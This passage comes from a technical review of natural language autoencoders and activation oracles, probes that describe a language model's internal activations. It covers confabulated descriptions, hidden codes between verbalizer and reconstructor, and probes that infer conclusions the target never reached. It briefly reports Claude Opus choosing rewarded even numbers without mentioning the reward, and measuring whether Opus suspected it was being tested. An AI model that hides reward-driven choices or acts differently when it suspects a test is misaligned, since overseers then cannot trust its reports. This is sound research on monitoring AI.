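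The method doesn't measure what the target itself contributes, because the inverter is trained to reproduce the input. In the shuffled PersonaQA set, for example, the target has learned to associate Mohammad Aziz with France. A perfect reconstruction would read "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the second model would probably answer "Pakistan". Training would penalize the inverter for writing "France". With Li and colleagues' simpler inverter, answers based on the reconstructions named the right country for 36% of people in the original version of PersonaQA, 2% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version. A model given the input text itself got exactly the same scores.

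A reconstruction could still be useful as a baseline for a probe that answers questions directly. If the reconstructed text leads to "Pakistan" and the direct probe outputs "France", the probe's answer is either wrong or reflects information the target added. On PersonaQA, an experimenter can tell which by checking the target's training data.

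## Whether rebuilding the activation keeps a description true

AVPO's reward depends on the source text, whereas the reward for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) depends on the activation. The NLA's reward is higher the more closely its second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone, with no check on whether the description is true. If a target model treats Alice Milliat as Belgian and this affects its activation at her name, a description that mentions Belgium could get a higher reward than one that mentions France.

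### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model that writes the description the activation verbalizer and the one that reads it the activation reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target, and a round trip has four steps:

1. The target reads a text, and the experimenter records its activation $h$ at one token. In the main experiments on Claude models, the activation came from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network.
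2. The verbalizer receives $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$, normally four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads $z$. It has only the target's layers up to the one that produced $h$, and a learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction $\hat h(z)$.
4. The squared distance between the two vectors gives the loss:

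$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always predicting the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}.$$

If predicting the mean gives an average squared error of 0.6 and the NLA's error is 0.18, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

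An unmodified copy of the target had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense when used as the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude was given only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the target's processing. After this stage, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

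The main training uses reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through the choice of words. For the open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by regression to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's latest descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to what it was after the warm start. FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

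### Why the reward might restrain a powerful probe

A verbalizer that ignored the activation and wrote something plausible would receive little reward, because the reconstructor needs words that distinguish this activation from others. The verbalizer also receives no question that could hint at an answer, and its descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, so useless claims leave less room for useful ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a verbalizer rewarded for fully encoding the activation may report honestly even where the target model would not.

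The reconstruction loss compares vectors, so a false description that produces the right vector scores as well as a true one. The reconstructor learns which activations words correspond to from the verbalizer's descriptions. If the verbalizer often names the Korean king Jungjong when the target model processes text about Korean court history, the reconstructor can learn to associate his name with those activations. The name then helps to rebuild them whether or not the text mentions him.

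The reward may also do little to train the verbalizer to report what the target represents as true. The reconstructor starts with the target's own early layers, so it might supply "Belgian" from the name "Alice Milliat" alone. A description that named her but left out her nationality could then score almost as well as one that included it.

### Tests for hidden codes

Two models that train together could also develop a code that humans can't read. In early runs without a warm start, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers began to write garbled text while FVE went up.

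Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for subtler codes in the finished NLAs by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing, translating into French and reordering the passages each caused only a small drop, which did not grow during training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences and rewriting it to remove contradictions both caused much larger drops. These two rewrites delete information, so the researchers do not regard the losses as clear evidence of a code. However, two contradictory claims cannot both be true, so if removing contradictions harms reconstruction, some of the claims that help reconstruction may be false.

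A translation also preserves false claims. If the verbalizer and reconstructor use "Jungjong" as a signal for Korean court history, the name can still serve as that signal in French. These tests can therefore detect a code that depends on wording or order but can miss one that depends on false content.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this second kind in small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. A fixed template generated the texts, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. One was about a detail that the target had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained it.

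To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on that verbalizer's descriptions. For the details affected by codes, the share of claims that influenced the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their influence, so the drop did not happen just because the new reconstructor was worse overall. The experiment shows that a description in readable English can still contain a code, but it used toy systems. Dingeto gives a different explanation for a released NLA built on Qwen2.5-7B, where the specific facts seem to be mostly missing from the activation.

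### How many claims the text supports

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the texts given to the target. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the checkable claims and judge whether each was true. Claims about themes were true 64% of the time, claims that named a person, place or other entity 28%, and claims about finer details 24%. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description named a particular set of Korean royal annals, which the passage did not mention, although it was about Korean historical records.

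They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but related claim harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions. A verbalizer could repeat the same error at several tokens too, however. All these checks concern claims about the input text, because nobody could verify the claims about the target's thinking.

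Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separated how useful a description is from how well the text supports it. A language model received only the description and answered multiple-choice questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. In a separate test, the same model received the description and the text, divided the description into claims and labelled each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It left out claims about hidden computation or about what would come next. The results for four NLAs that Anthropic had released were:

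| Target model | Classification questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description's tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A description can get most details wrong and still convey the subject, language and tone of a text. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames resemble Grizzell, so they may have helped the reconstructor even though they would mislead a reader.

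The judge compared claims only with the text. If a target had learned that Milliat was Belgian, a description that correctly reported this would still count as unsupported or contradicted. The figures in the table could therefore overstate how often descriptions are wrong about the activation. Such cases are probably rare in ordinary web text, and invented names like Scott Gellell are hard to explain as something the target had learned.

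### Whether training makes confabulation worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect it to fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs by the same method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that confabulation increased as FVE rose. The correlation between FVE and their confabulation index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

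The studies disagree less than they appear to. The index averages the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects, each divided by its value after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined during training, so the studies disagree only about the first measure. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the false claims, because any two quantities that both increase during training will be strongly correlated.

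A real difference remains, since the share of unsupported claims also rose in the reruns. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied large Claude models on text resembling pretraining data, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and warm-start summaries written by Claude. Lek and colleagues studied models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on text from the sources of their classification questions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge and warm-start summaries written by a Qwen model. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

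An initialisation study that Lek and colleagues cite supports their position for small models. The study used NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, with Claude Opus 4.8 marking the claims. With a normal warm start, the share of plausible claims, meaning those true of the text, fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

The same study tested how far the result depends on the warm start. In one version, every summary ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this statement but stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A statement that is the same for every activation cannot help tell activations apart, so training for reconstruction favors dropping it.

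In another version, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. After this warm start, FVE was 0.33, versus 0.61 for the normal version. By the end of training it reached 0.68, close to the normal version's 0.70, but only 0.7% of the claims were plausible. Training for reconstruction had removed the useless sentence about Carthage but kept the false statements, which varied with the text and so carried information about it.

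Even in the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. The passage about the final token contributes most to reconstruction, and an NLA whose warm start contained only that passage reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words about the end of the text may therefore account for much of a high score, even if the rest of the description is wrong.

### Telling similar texts apart

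Descriptions did become more specific during training, and Lek and colleagues measured this with what they call hard-negative separation. They paired texts that used similar words but gave different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answered the question "Who lent the book?" once with the description of the right text and once with the description of the other. The separation is

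$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z_{\mathrm{matched}})}{p(y\mid z_{\mathrm{hard}})},$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. A description that mentioned only a loan of a book would give a separation of zero.

The separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred training steps (a nat is about 1.44 bits), mostly because the wrong description misled the judge more. The benefit of the right description over no description, which is closer to the saving discussed in earlier sections, grew from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49 nats, or about 0.45–0.7 bits. A judge undecided between two answers can gain at most 1 bit, so the descriptions supplied a good part of the information needed but left a lot of uncertainty.

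### Picking out an activation without describing it correctly

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes a description's ability to identify an activation, or pick it out from among others, from its ability to discriminate between true and false accounts of the same activation. NLA training rewards only the ability to identify.

The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. To test whether a description identifies its activation, Denamganaï passed each description through the reconstructor and looked for the activation closest to the result. This method picked the right activation among 40 with an accuracy of 0.950. After a second model edited the descriptions to make a single claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright", the accuracy was 0.949.

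High accuracy on this test requires little information. Choosing one of 40 activations takes about 5.3 bits, and a description of a hundred words can carry far more. The description can contain many errors and still be closer to its own activation than to any of the others.

The discrimination test compared each original description with versions that differed in one claim. The original gave the better reconstruction 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only 35 conversations had suitable edits, and the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with no discrimination.

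The edits made so little difference because they moved the reconstruction mostly sideways, neither toward nor away from the true activation. The reconstruction already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees, but a false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so the score was more sensitive to harmless rewording than to false claims.

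The 60.2% is hard to interpret, however, because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues' judge rejected 92.6% of the claims from the released NLA for this model, so many edits probably replaced one false claim with another. In those cases, we shouldn't expect the original to do better. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how well reconstruction separates truth from falsehood. The identification test doesn't have this problem, because changing a claim there made almost no difference, whether or not the claim had been true.

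### How much the score depends on details

Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA by replacing each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements worsened reconstruction by more than a small threshold. This is a lower bound, because the test detected only 28% of topics known to be in the activation. Still, the descriptions rebuilt the activations well, even though reconstruction depended very little on most individual claims.

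A blog post from July 2026, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, seems to contradict this. It reports that about 90% of the specific claims made by an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B had no support in the text. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while replacing the topics and styles lowered it by 0.072. The post concludes that the reconstructor relies mainly on the details, most of which are false.

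The two results are compatible if each detail contributes little and a description contains many details. The replacements also changed more than details. In one example, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment", which changes the subject from maps to payments. Names convey a theme in few words, so a reconstructor could rely heavily on names without needing the correct ones. This would also explain why false but related claims helped reconstruction in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test.

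### Changing what the reward measures

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the reconstructor's single guess. Suppose activations point right, left, up or down equally often, and a description states only that the direction is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the reward does not increase. When both the activation and the guess have length 1, the lowest possible expected loss is

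$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of the activations that fit the description. Right and left average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the loss is 2 with or without the description.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. The noisy copy is

$$x=a h+b\epsilon,\qquad a^2+b^2=1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise (in practice, they first standardise the activation). The reconstructor has to work out which part is noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" settles the matter, so the description now earns a reward.

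The amount of noise matters. A nearly clean copy reveals the activation without any description, while a copy that is almost all noise leaves the reconstructor with only the mean. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the error over a range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb E\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert_2^2\,d\lambda,$$

with $\lambda=\log(a^2/b^2)$. This reward comes from a lower bound on how probable the activation is, given the description. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" earns about $\log 2$ nats, or 1 bit, which is the information needed to halve the options.

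Flow-NLA kept the descriptions about as useful and made fewer unsupported claims:

| Target model | Classification, standard NLA | Classification, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

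Even the best of these NLAs made more unsupported claims than supported ones. It is unclear why Flow-NLA helped. The argument about opposite directions explains how the new reward can credit more information, but false statements can carry information too. Flow-NLA also differs in other ways, such as scoring descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

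The July blog post tried a more direct remedy, an extra reward for names and numbers that occur in the source text. After 800 further training steps, the share of names and numbers that occur in the text rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE barely changed (from 0.413 to 0.419). This is good evidence that false details are not necessary for that level of reconstruction. But training rewarded this measure directly, and it counts only exact matches. Like AVPO, the extra reward gives no credit for a true report of something that the target believes but the text never mentions.

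Dingeto instead trained the target to keep chosen facts easy to extract. In the artificial scenarios, new verbalizers then reported those facts almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, linear probes could extract the chosen content, but a new verbalizer stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. Someone must choose the facts in advance, and the training changes the model the researchers want to inspect.

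### From identifying a state to explaining it

A reader can check names and topics against a text, but the claims that matter most to someone inspecting a model are about what an internal state does. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction cannot support these claims. Their example is a description that combines two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not change the reconstruction score much.

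They read the deletion experiment the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measured closeness to the right region of activation space. True claims would then do best because they are usually the closest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input, so the experiment did not test any claims about the model's reasoning.

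Words about purpose can affect the reconstruction, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a target's behaviour with vectors built from edited descriptions. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that such words affect the score only through where they move the vector. If "softening bad news" and "estimating social class" led to equally good reconstructions, the true description would not score higher. They are right about the score, but their argument doesn't establish how often a false account of a state's purpose would reconstruct as well as a true one.

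They propose that NLA reports should separate claims that identify a state from claims that explain it, and that researchers should test the explanations by changing the target. They also propose reporting the confabulation rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the rate for the rest. Treating that rate as a minimum needs some caution, because a verbalizer could be more accurate about a model's plans than about names in its input, although no result so far shows this.

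A high FVE shows that the description gives the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer much of the information that distinguishes an activation from the average one. It does not guarantee that a human reader would get the same information from the words, that any particular claim is true, or that the description mentions what an investigator is looking for. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a belief or plan that strongly affects the target's behaviour may account for only a small part of the variance. Training would then barely reward the verbalizer for reporting it.

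## Whether the probe infers what the target never concluded

A probe's description can fit an activation well and still attribute to the target a conclusion that only the probe has drawn. Suppose a maths problem gives a swimming pool's floor area but not its length, which the solution requires. A probe that recovers the problem from the activations can infer that the length is missing, whether or not the target has. Changing the target's internal state while keeping the probed tokens the same can help show which model drew the conclusion. Gong and colleagues use a version of this test, swapping the activation while keeping the list of candidate phrases fixed.

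If the probe's answer changes, the interpretation depends on how the experimenter changed the target's state. Editing the earlier text also changes what a probe could recover, whereas steering or fine-tuning the target does not change the prompt.

### The same phrase after different problems

*current activation oracles are hard to use* applied the test to Qwen3-32B and got the same classification for 53 of 54 phrases. The full experiment had three conditions. In the third, the target worked on the incomplete problem, but the experimenters spliced in the exact phrase it had written while solving the complete one.

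| Problem the target read | Source of the probed phrase | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

Every report of missing information in the first row was false. The oracle reported missing information more often when the target wrote its own words about an incomplete problem, but the increase disappeared once the words were the same, so it probably came from the wording. The oracle did not name the missing measurement in any of the 54 cases.

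The oracle evidently did not pick up the target's confusion from these phrases, but a phrase like "That means we only need to" might carry little trace of a missing length. A linear probe that could tell the two conditions apart on identical tokens would have shown that the information was there. The sample is also small, with 54 phrases from 25 pairs of problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a significant improvement on its own same-token test after changes that included training on the target's written reasoning, so part of the failure may be due to how the original oracles were trained.

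### Arithmetic and changes of mind

In another test from the post, Qwen3-32B had to answer arithmetic problems without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to say what number was coming. The oracle answered "the number 10" for problems whose correct answers were −8,369, 909, 2,408 and 138. When the question was worded differently, it answered 12 for two of these problems and 123456789 for another. It kept giving the same numbers whether the activations came from the whole prompt or only from the formatting tokens before the answer, and it failed even on 1 + 1.

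The oracle seems to have made up its answer, since it would have been right if it had recovered "1 + 1" and done the sum itself. On the longer problems, the target may not have computed the correct answer either, so there may have been no correct answer for the oracle to read. The experimenters also did not check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely answers.

The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why the target was about to reconsider its reasoning. Reasoning models often break off with "Wait" and reconsider, and the experimenters collected 2,300 such moments from Qwen's work on arithmetic problems. About 10% of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the experimenters removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

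They then took problems on which the oracle had been right, introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, and kept the probed tokens the same. Of 15 edited cases, the oracle's answer changed correctly in eight, changed to something wrong in two and stayed the same in five. All eight correct answers restated a keyword from just before the probed tokens. In one case, the original text used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the oracle mentioned algebraic identities. The edited text checked only the last digit, and the oracle mentioned uncertainty "beyond the last digit".

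The activations clearly affected these eight answers, because the probed tokens and the question were the same each time. But the oracle could have recovered "units digit" from the text and inferred that the target was unsure about the other digits. The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future evaluations include tasks that text inversion can't solve and a no-activation control.

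### What the oracle did read

Steering gave a clearer positive result. The experimenters added a vector for the concept of a pirate to the target's activations at various strengths and asked the oracle what the target was thinking about. At a strength of 0.5, the target wrote "Ahoy, matey!" At 0.15, its reply was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read the reply detected no change, but the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea".

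The text contained nothing about the sea, so text inversion can't easily explain this. The oracle must have used the activations, but it only had to recognise a concept that the experimenters had put there, and the post gives details for just one concept. The test shows that an oracle can detect a state before it affects the text, but the target had not reached a conclusion for the oracle to report.

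The oracle also predicted neighbouring tokens in the target's reasoning better than a language model that saw only the probed tokens. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.45 against the text-only model's 0.20 for previous tokens, and 0.38 against 0.30 for next tokens. The activations therefore supplied information beyond the probed tokens, but recovering previous tokens is text inversion. On 15 multiple-choice questions about why the target was reconsidering, the oracle scored 66% and the text-only model 47%, a difference of about three answers.

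### Reasoning that the target does not write down

Reading a model's activations would be most useful when the model solves a problem without writing out any steps. Researchers tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 900 school competition problems. Each target had to answer immediately, and the NLA described the target's activation at the last token before the answer. Several instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded how well each description accounted for the answer. The figures below are for Gemma on the 123 easiest problems.

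| What the description contained | Gemma right (45 problems) | Gemma wrong (78 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned Gemma's answer | 84% | 47% |
| Singled out that answer | 42% | 0% |
| At least hinted at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% |
| Resembled a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

Llama's results were similar, while Qwen's descriptions were much less informative. We would expect the difference between the columns if Gemma reasoned properly on the problems it got right and guessed on many of the others. We would also expect it if the verbalizer recovered the problem and made up the steps, because it is easier to invent steps that lead to a right answer than to a wrong one.

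In 24% of the cases where Gemma answered wrongly, the description mentioned the correct answer. Gemma might have considered that answer and dropped it in a later layer, or the verbalizer might have supplied it. Some matches could also be luck, because many descriptions listed several numbers. Gemma often seems not to have settled on its answer by the layer the NLA reads. Linear probes predicted the answer's first token about 80% of the time from the last layer, but from the NLA's layer they did no better than always guessing "1". This result is tentative because the researchers had little data to train the probes.

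To test how well made-up descriptions could reconstruct the target's activations, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write NLA descriptions from the problem statements, with ten real descriptions as examples and no activations. The best of ten made-up descriptions reconstructed the activation as well as the real one did, although a single made-up description usually did worse. Choosing the best of ten requires the true activation and can add up to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information about it. Even so, the comparison shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that the target performed the steps in a description.

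The NLAs may also be too imprecise for this job. In one problem, a buyer with $1 wants as many cans of soup as possible at 24 cents each. Across versions of the problem that differed only in price, always predicting the average activation gave a smaller error than any of the three NLAs. Gemma's descriptions still captured some of the differences between prices, but the error could easily hide reasoning that depends on the exact numbers.

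The same researchers found that an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B appeared to solve problems itself. Given activations from the problem text, it often wrote a convincing solution that ended in the right answer, and it seemed to do so just as often when the target had got the problem badly wrong. Given activations only from meaningless tokens after the problem, it sometimes solved a different problem. For example, one question asked for the fewest teams of at most eight that 128 students could form, and the target correctly answered 16. The oracle's solution instead divided 32 people into four groups of eight.

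### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

An intervention can test whether the content of a description matters to the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if Opus had planned the rhyme. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, with "house" for "habit" and "cheese" for "carrot". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference $\Delta$ between them became a steering direction, added only at the line break:

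$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

At a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the direction derived from the edit influences what Opus writes, but not that the verbalizer read a plan. The verbalizer could have recovered "carrot" and "grab it" and inferred the rhyme itself, and a vector pointing towards "mouse" would still have pushed Opus towards that word. Some of the evidence for a real plan comes from earlier work, which found by other methods that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents "rabbit" as a candidate rhyme at the end of the first line. Replacing the activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited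 description consistently led to "mouse" in Haiku but had no effect in Opus.

In a second experiment, Opus's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one token of the instructions and steered with the resulting vectors. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description captured something Opus used to choose its answer. However, the behaviour itself was fragile and did not appear on the public version of the model.

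A random vector is also a weak control. The researchers who tested NLAs on competition problems used vectors from other problems as controls instead. In one problem, Gemma was asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite, and it answered 561 instead of 6. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, it answered 6.

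Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the same error without seeing the description, so the description is weaker evidence that the probe read a hidden error than it seems. Vectors from other problems also corrected Gemma's answer 17% of the time. Across 65 candidate problems, the vector from a problem's own description corrected the answer in 11 cases, and a vector from a random other problem corrected it in 10. So in most of these cases, disturbing the activation probably mattered more than the content of the edit.

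When steering results are ambiguous, evidence from a separate method can help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an output, showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus was still reading the problem, so the target does seem to have reached the conclusion itself.

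### Vectors that no text produced

A probe can also describe a state that its target was never in. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built vectors by arithmetic on the activations for single words, following the classic example

$$v = h(\text{king}) - h(\text{man}) + h(\text{woman}).$$

Let $v$ be the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman". If activations follow the pattern known from older word vectors, $v$ should be close to the vector for "queen". The released NLAs for four models were given 30,176 such combinations, made from a standard set of analogies on subjects such as capitals, currencies and past tenses. When the activations came from the words' own positions, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the missing fourth word. The descriptions often mentioned the two added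 words but almost never the subtracted one.

Two controls tested whether the verbalizer was just writing down an input word and then a related one. In the first, descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the answer even more often, in 91% to 95% of cases. The second covered cases where the verbalizer never named the answer from the activation for the third word ("woman" in the example) alone. It still named the answer in 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector.

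The target can't have concluded "queen" here, because it never processed a text that produced $v$. The target's activations may be arranged so regularly that the sum lands near "queen", and the verbalizer describes it as it would any nearby activation. In that case, the answer comes mostly from the target's learned geometry. Alternatively, the verbalizer might detect traces of all three words and solve the analogy in its own layers. The controls don't exclude this. Checking which word's real activation lies closest to each combined vector would help, since a verbalizer doesn't have to solve an analogy if the vector is already almost the same as the one for "queen".

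A correct description of a vector does not show that the content described was ever part of the target's computation. For example, Blasi Núñez and colleagues also use the method to describe the difference between two models' activations. This difference can reveal what fine-tuning changed, but it is not a state that either model was in.

### Calculations hidden behind dots

Some models answer hard questions better if a row of dots separates the question from the answer, even though the dots contain no information. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that the dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. To recover the hidden steps, they applied the logit lens to the activations at the dots, subtracted the average result across examples, and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A judge language model then read these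 tokens without seeing the question and named the values the target had been using.

This method splits the reader into a logit lens, which can infer almost nothing, and a judge, which can infer a great deal. On the equations, the value to be recovered was an intermediate result that did not appear in the prompt. It was among the lens's top two numbers in 82.1% of the cases DeepSeek got right, and adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge raised this only to 82.6%. The lens can't solve equations, so DeepSeek must have computed the value itself.

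The judge mattered far more when DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements. Both numbers were in the lens's top two in 35.2% of cases, and Sonnet named both in 82.3%. Brauer and colleagues ran three controls on the list:

- With another example's list, Sonnet named both numbers in none of 244 cases.
- With only the numbers left on the list, it succeeded in 36.4% of cases, about the same as the lens alone.
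- With the two correct numbers replaced by random ones and the other tokens left in place, it still succeeded in 39.2%.

They conclude that the judge selects numbers from the list rather than generating them, but the last control suggests that it does both. When the correct numbers were missing, Sonnet must have worked them out from other clues. One list, for instance, included the Chinese word for boron, whose atomic number is 5. Swapping in another example's list rules out guessing from the general nature of the task, but it can't reveal this kind of inference because it also removes the clues.

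Further experiments showed that DeepSeek used what it stored at the dots. Brauer and colleagues copied the attention data for the dots from one equation problem into another. This moved the answer to the first problem from rank 236 to rank 15 among the possible next tokens, though that answer became the output in only 6.4% of cases. In the atomic-number task, copying just the 12 positions where the lens found the first number had 93% of the effect of copying all 53.

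The problems DeepSeek got wrong could be a good test of generative probes. In those cases, the lens found both atomic numbers but not their sum, so DeepSeek seems to have retrieved the facts and failed to add them. If a probe reported 80 for tungsten (74) and carbon (6), it would probably have done the addition itself.

### Whether one activation leaves less room for inference

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer with one activation is "structurally less able" to draw extra inferences than a model with the whole transcript. Li and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since text inversion recovered little of the exact wording from a single activation.

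But the verbalizer may need only one clue, such as "Nantes" or "boron", to make an inference. It can also develop an idea over a full stack of layers and up to about 500 tokens of its own writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could in principle describe structure that the activation does not contain.

A probe can also invent more when it has less to infer from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that hallucinations decreased roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. A probe also always has other input besides the activations. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* describes an oracle asked to judge whether its target knew it was being tested. The oracle cited a "structured format" and a "specific layer mention" as signs of a controlled environment, but both were features of the oracle's own prompt.

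The limit also applies only to each description separately, and investigators usually read many. To measure whether Opus suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of them showed suspicion. That rule does not combine clues across descriptions, but a person who reads all 50 and pieces together a motive is making the kind of inference that limiting the probe to a single activation was supposed to prevent.

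The results on competition problems are consistent with the claim so far. The oracle, given activations from the whole problem, wrote full solutions, while the NLAs, given one activation, rarely did. But the oracle was also answering a question and was trained differently. A fairer comparison would ask one probe the same question with one, ten and fifty activations from problems the target got wrong, and count how often it gives the correct answer instead of the target's.

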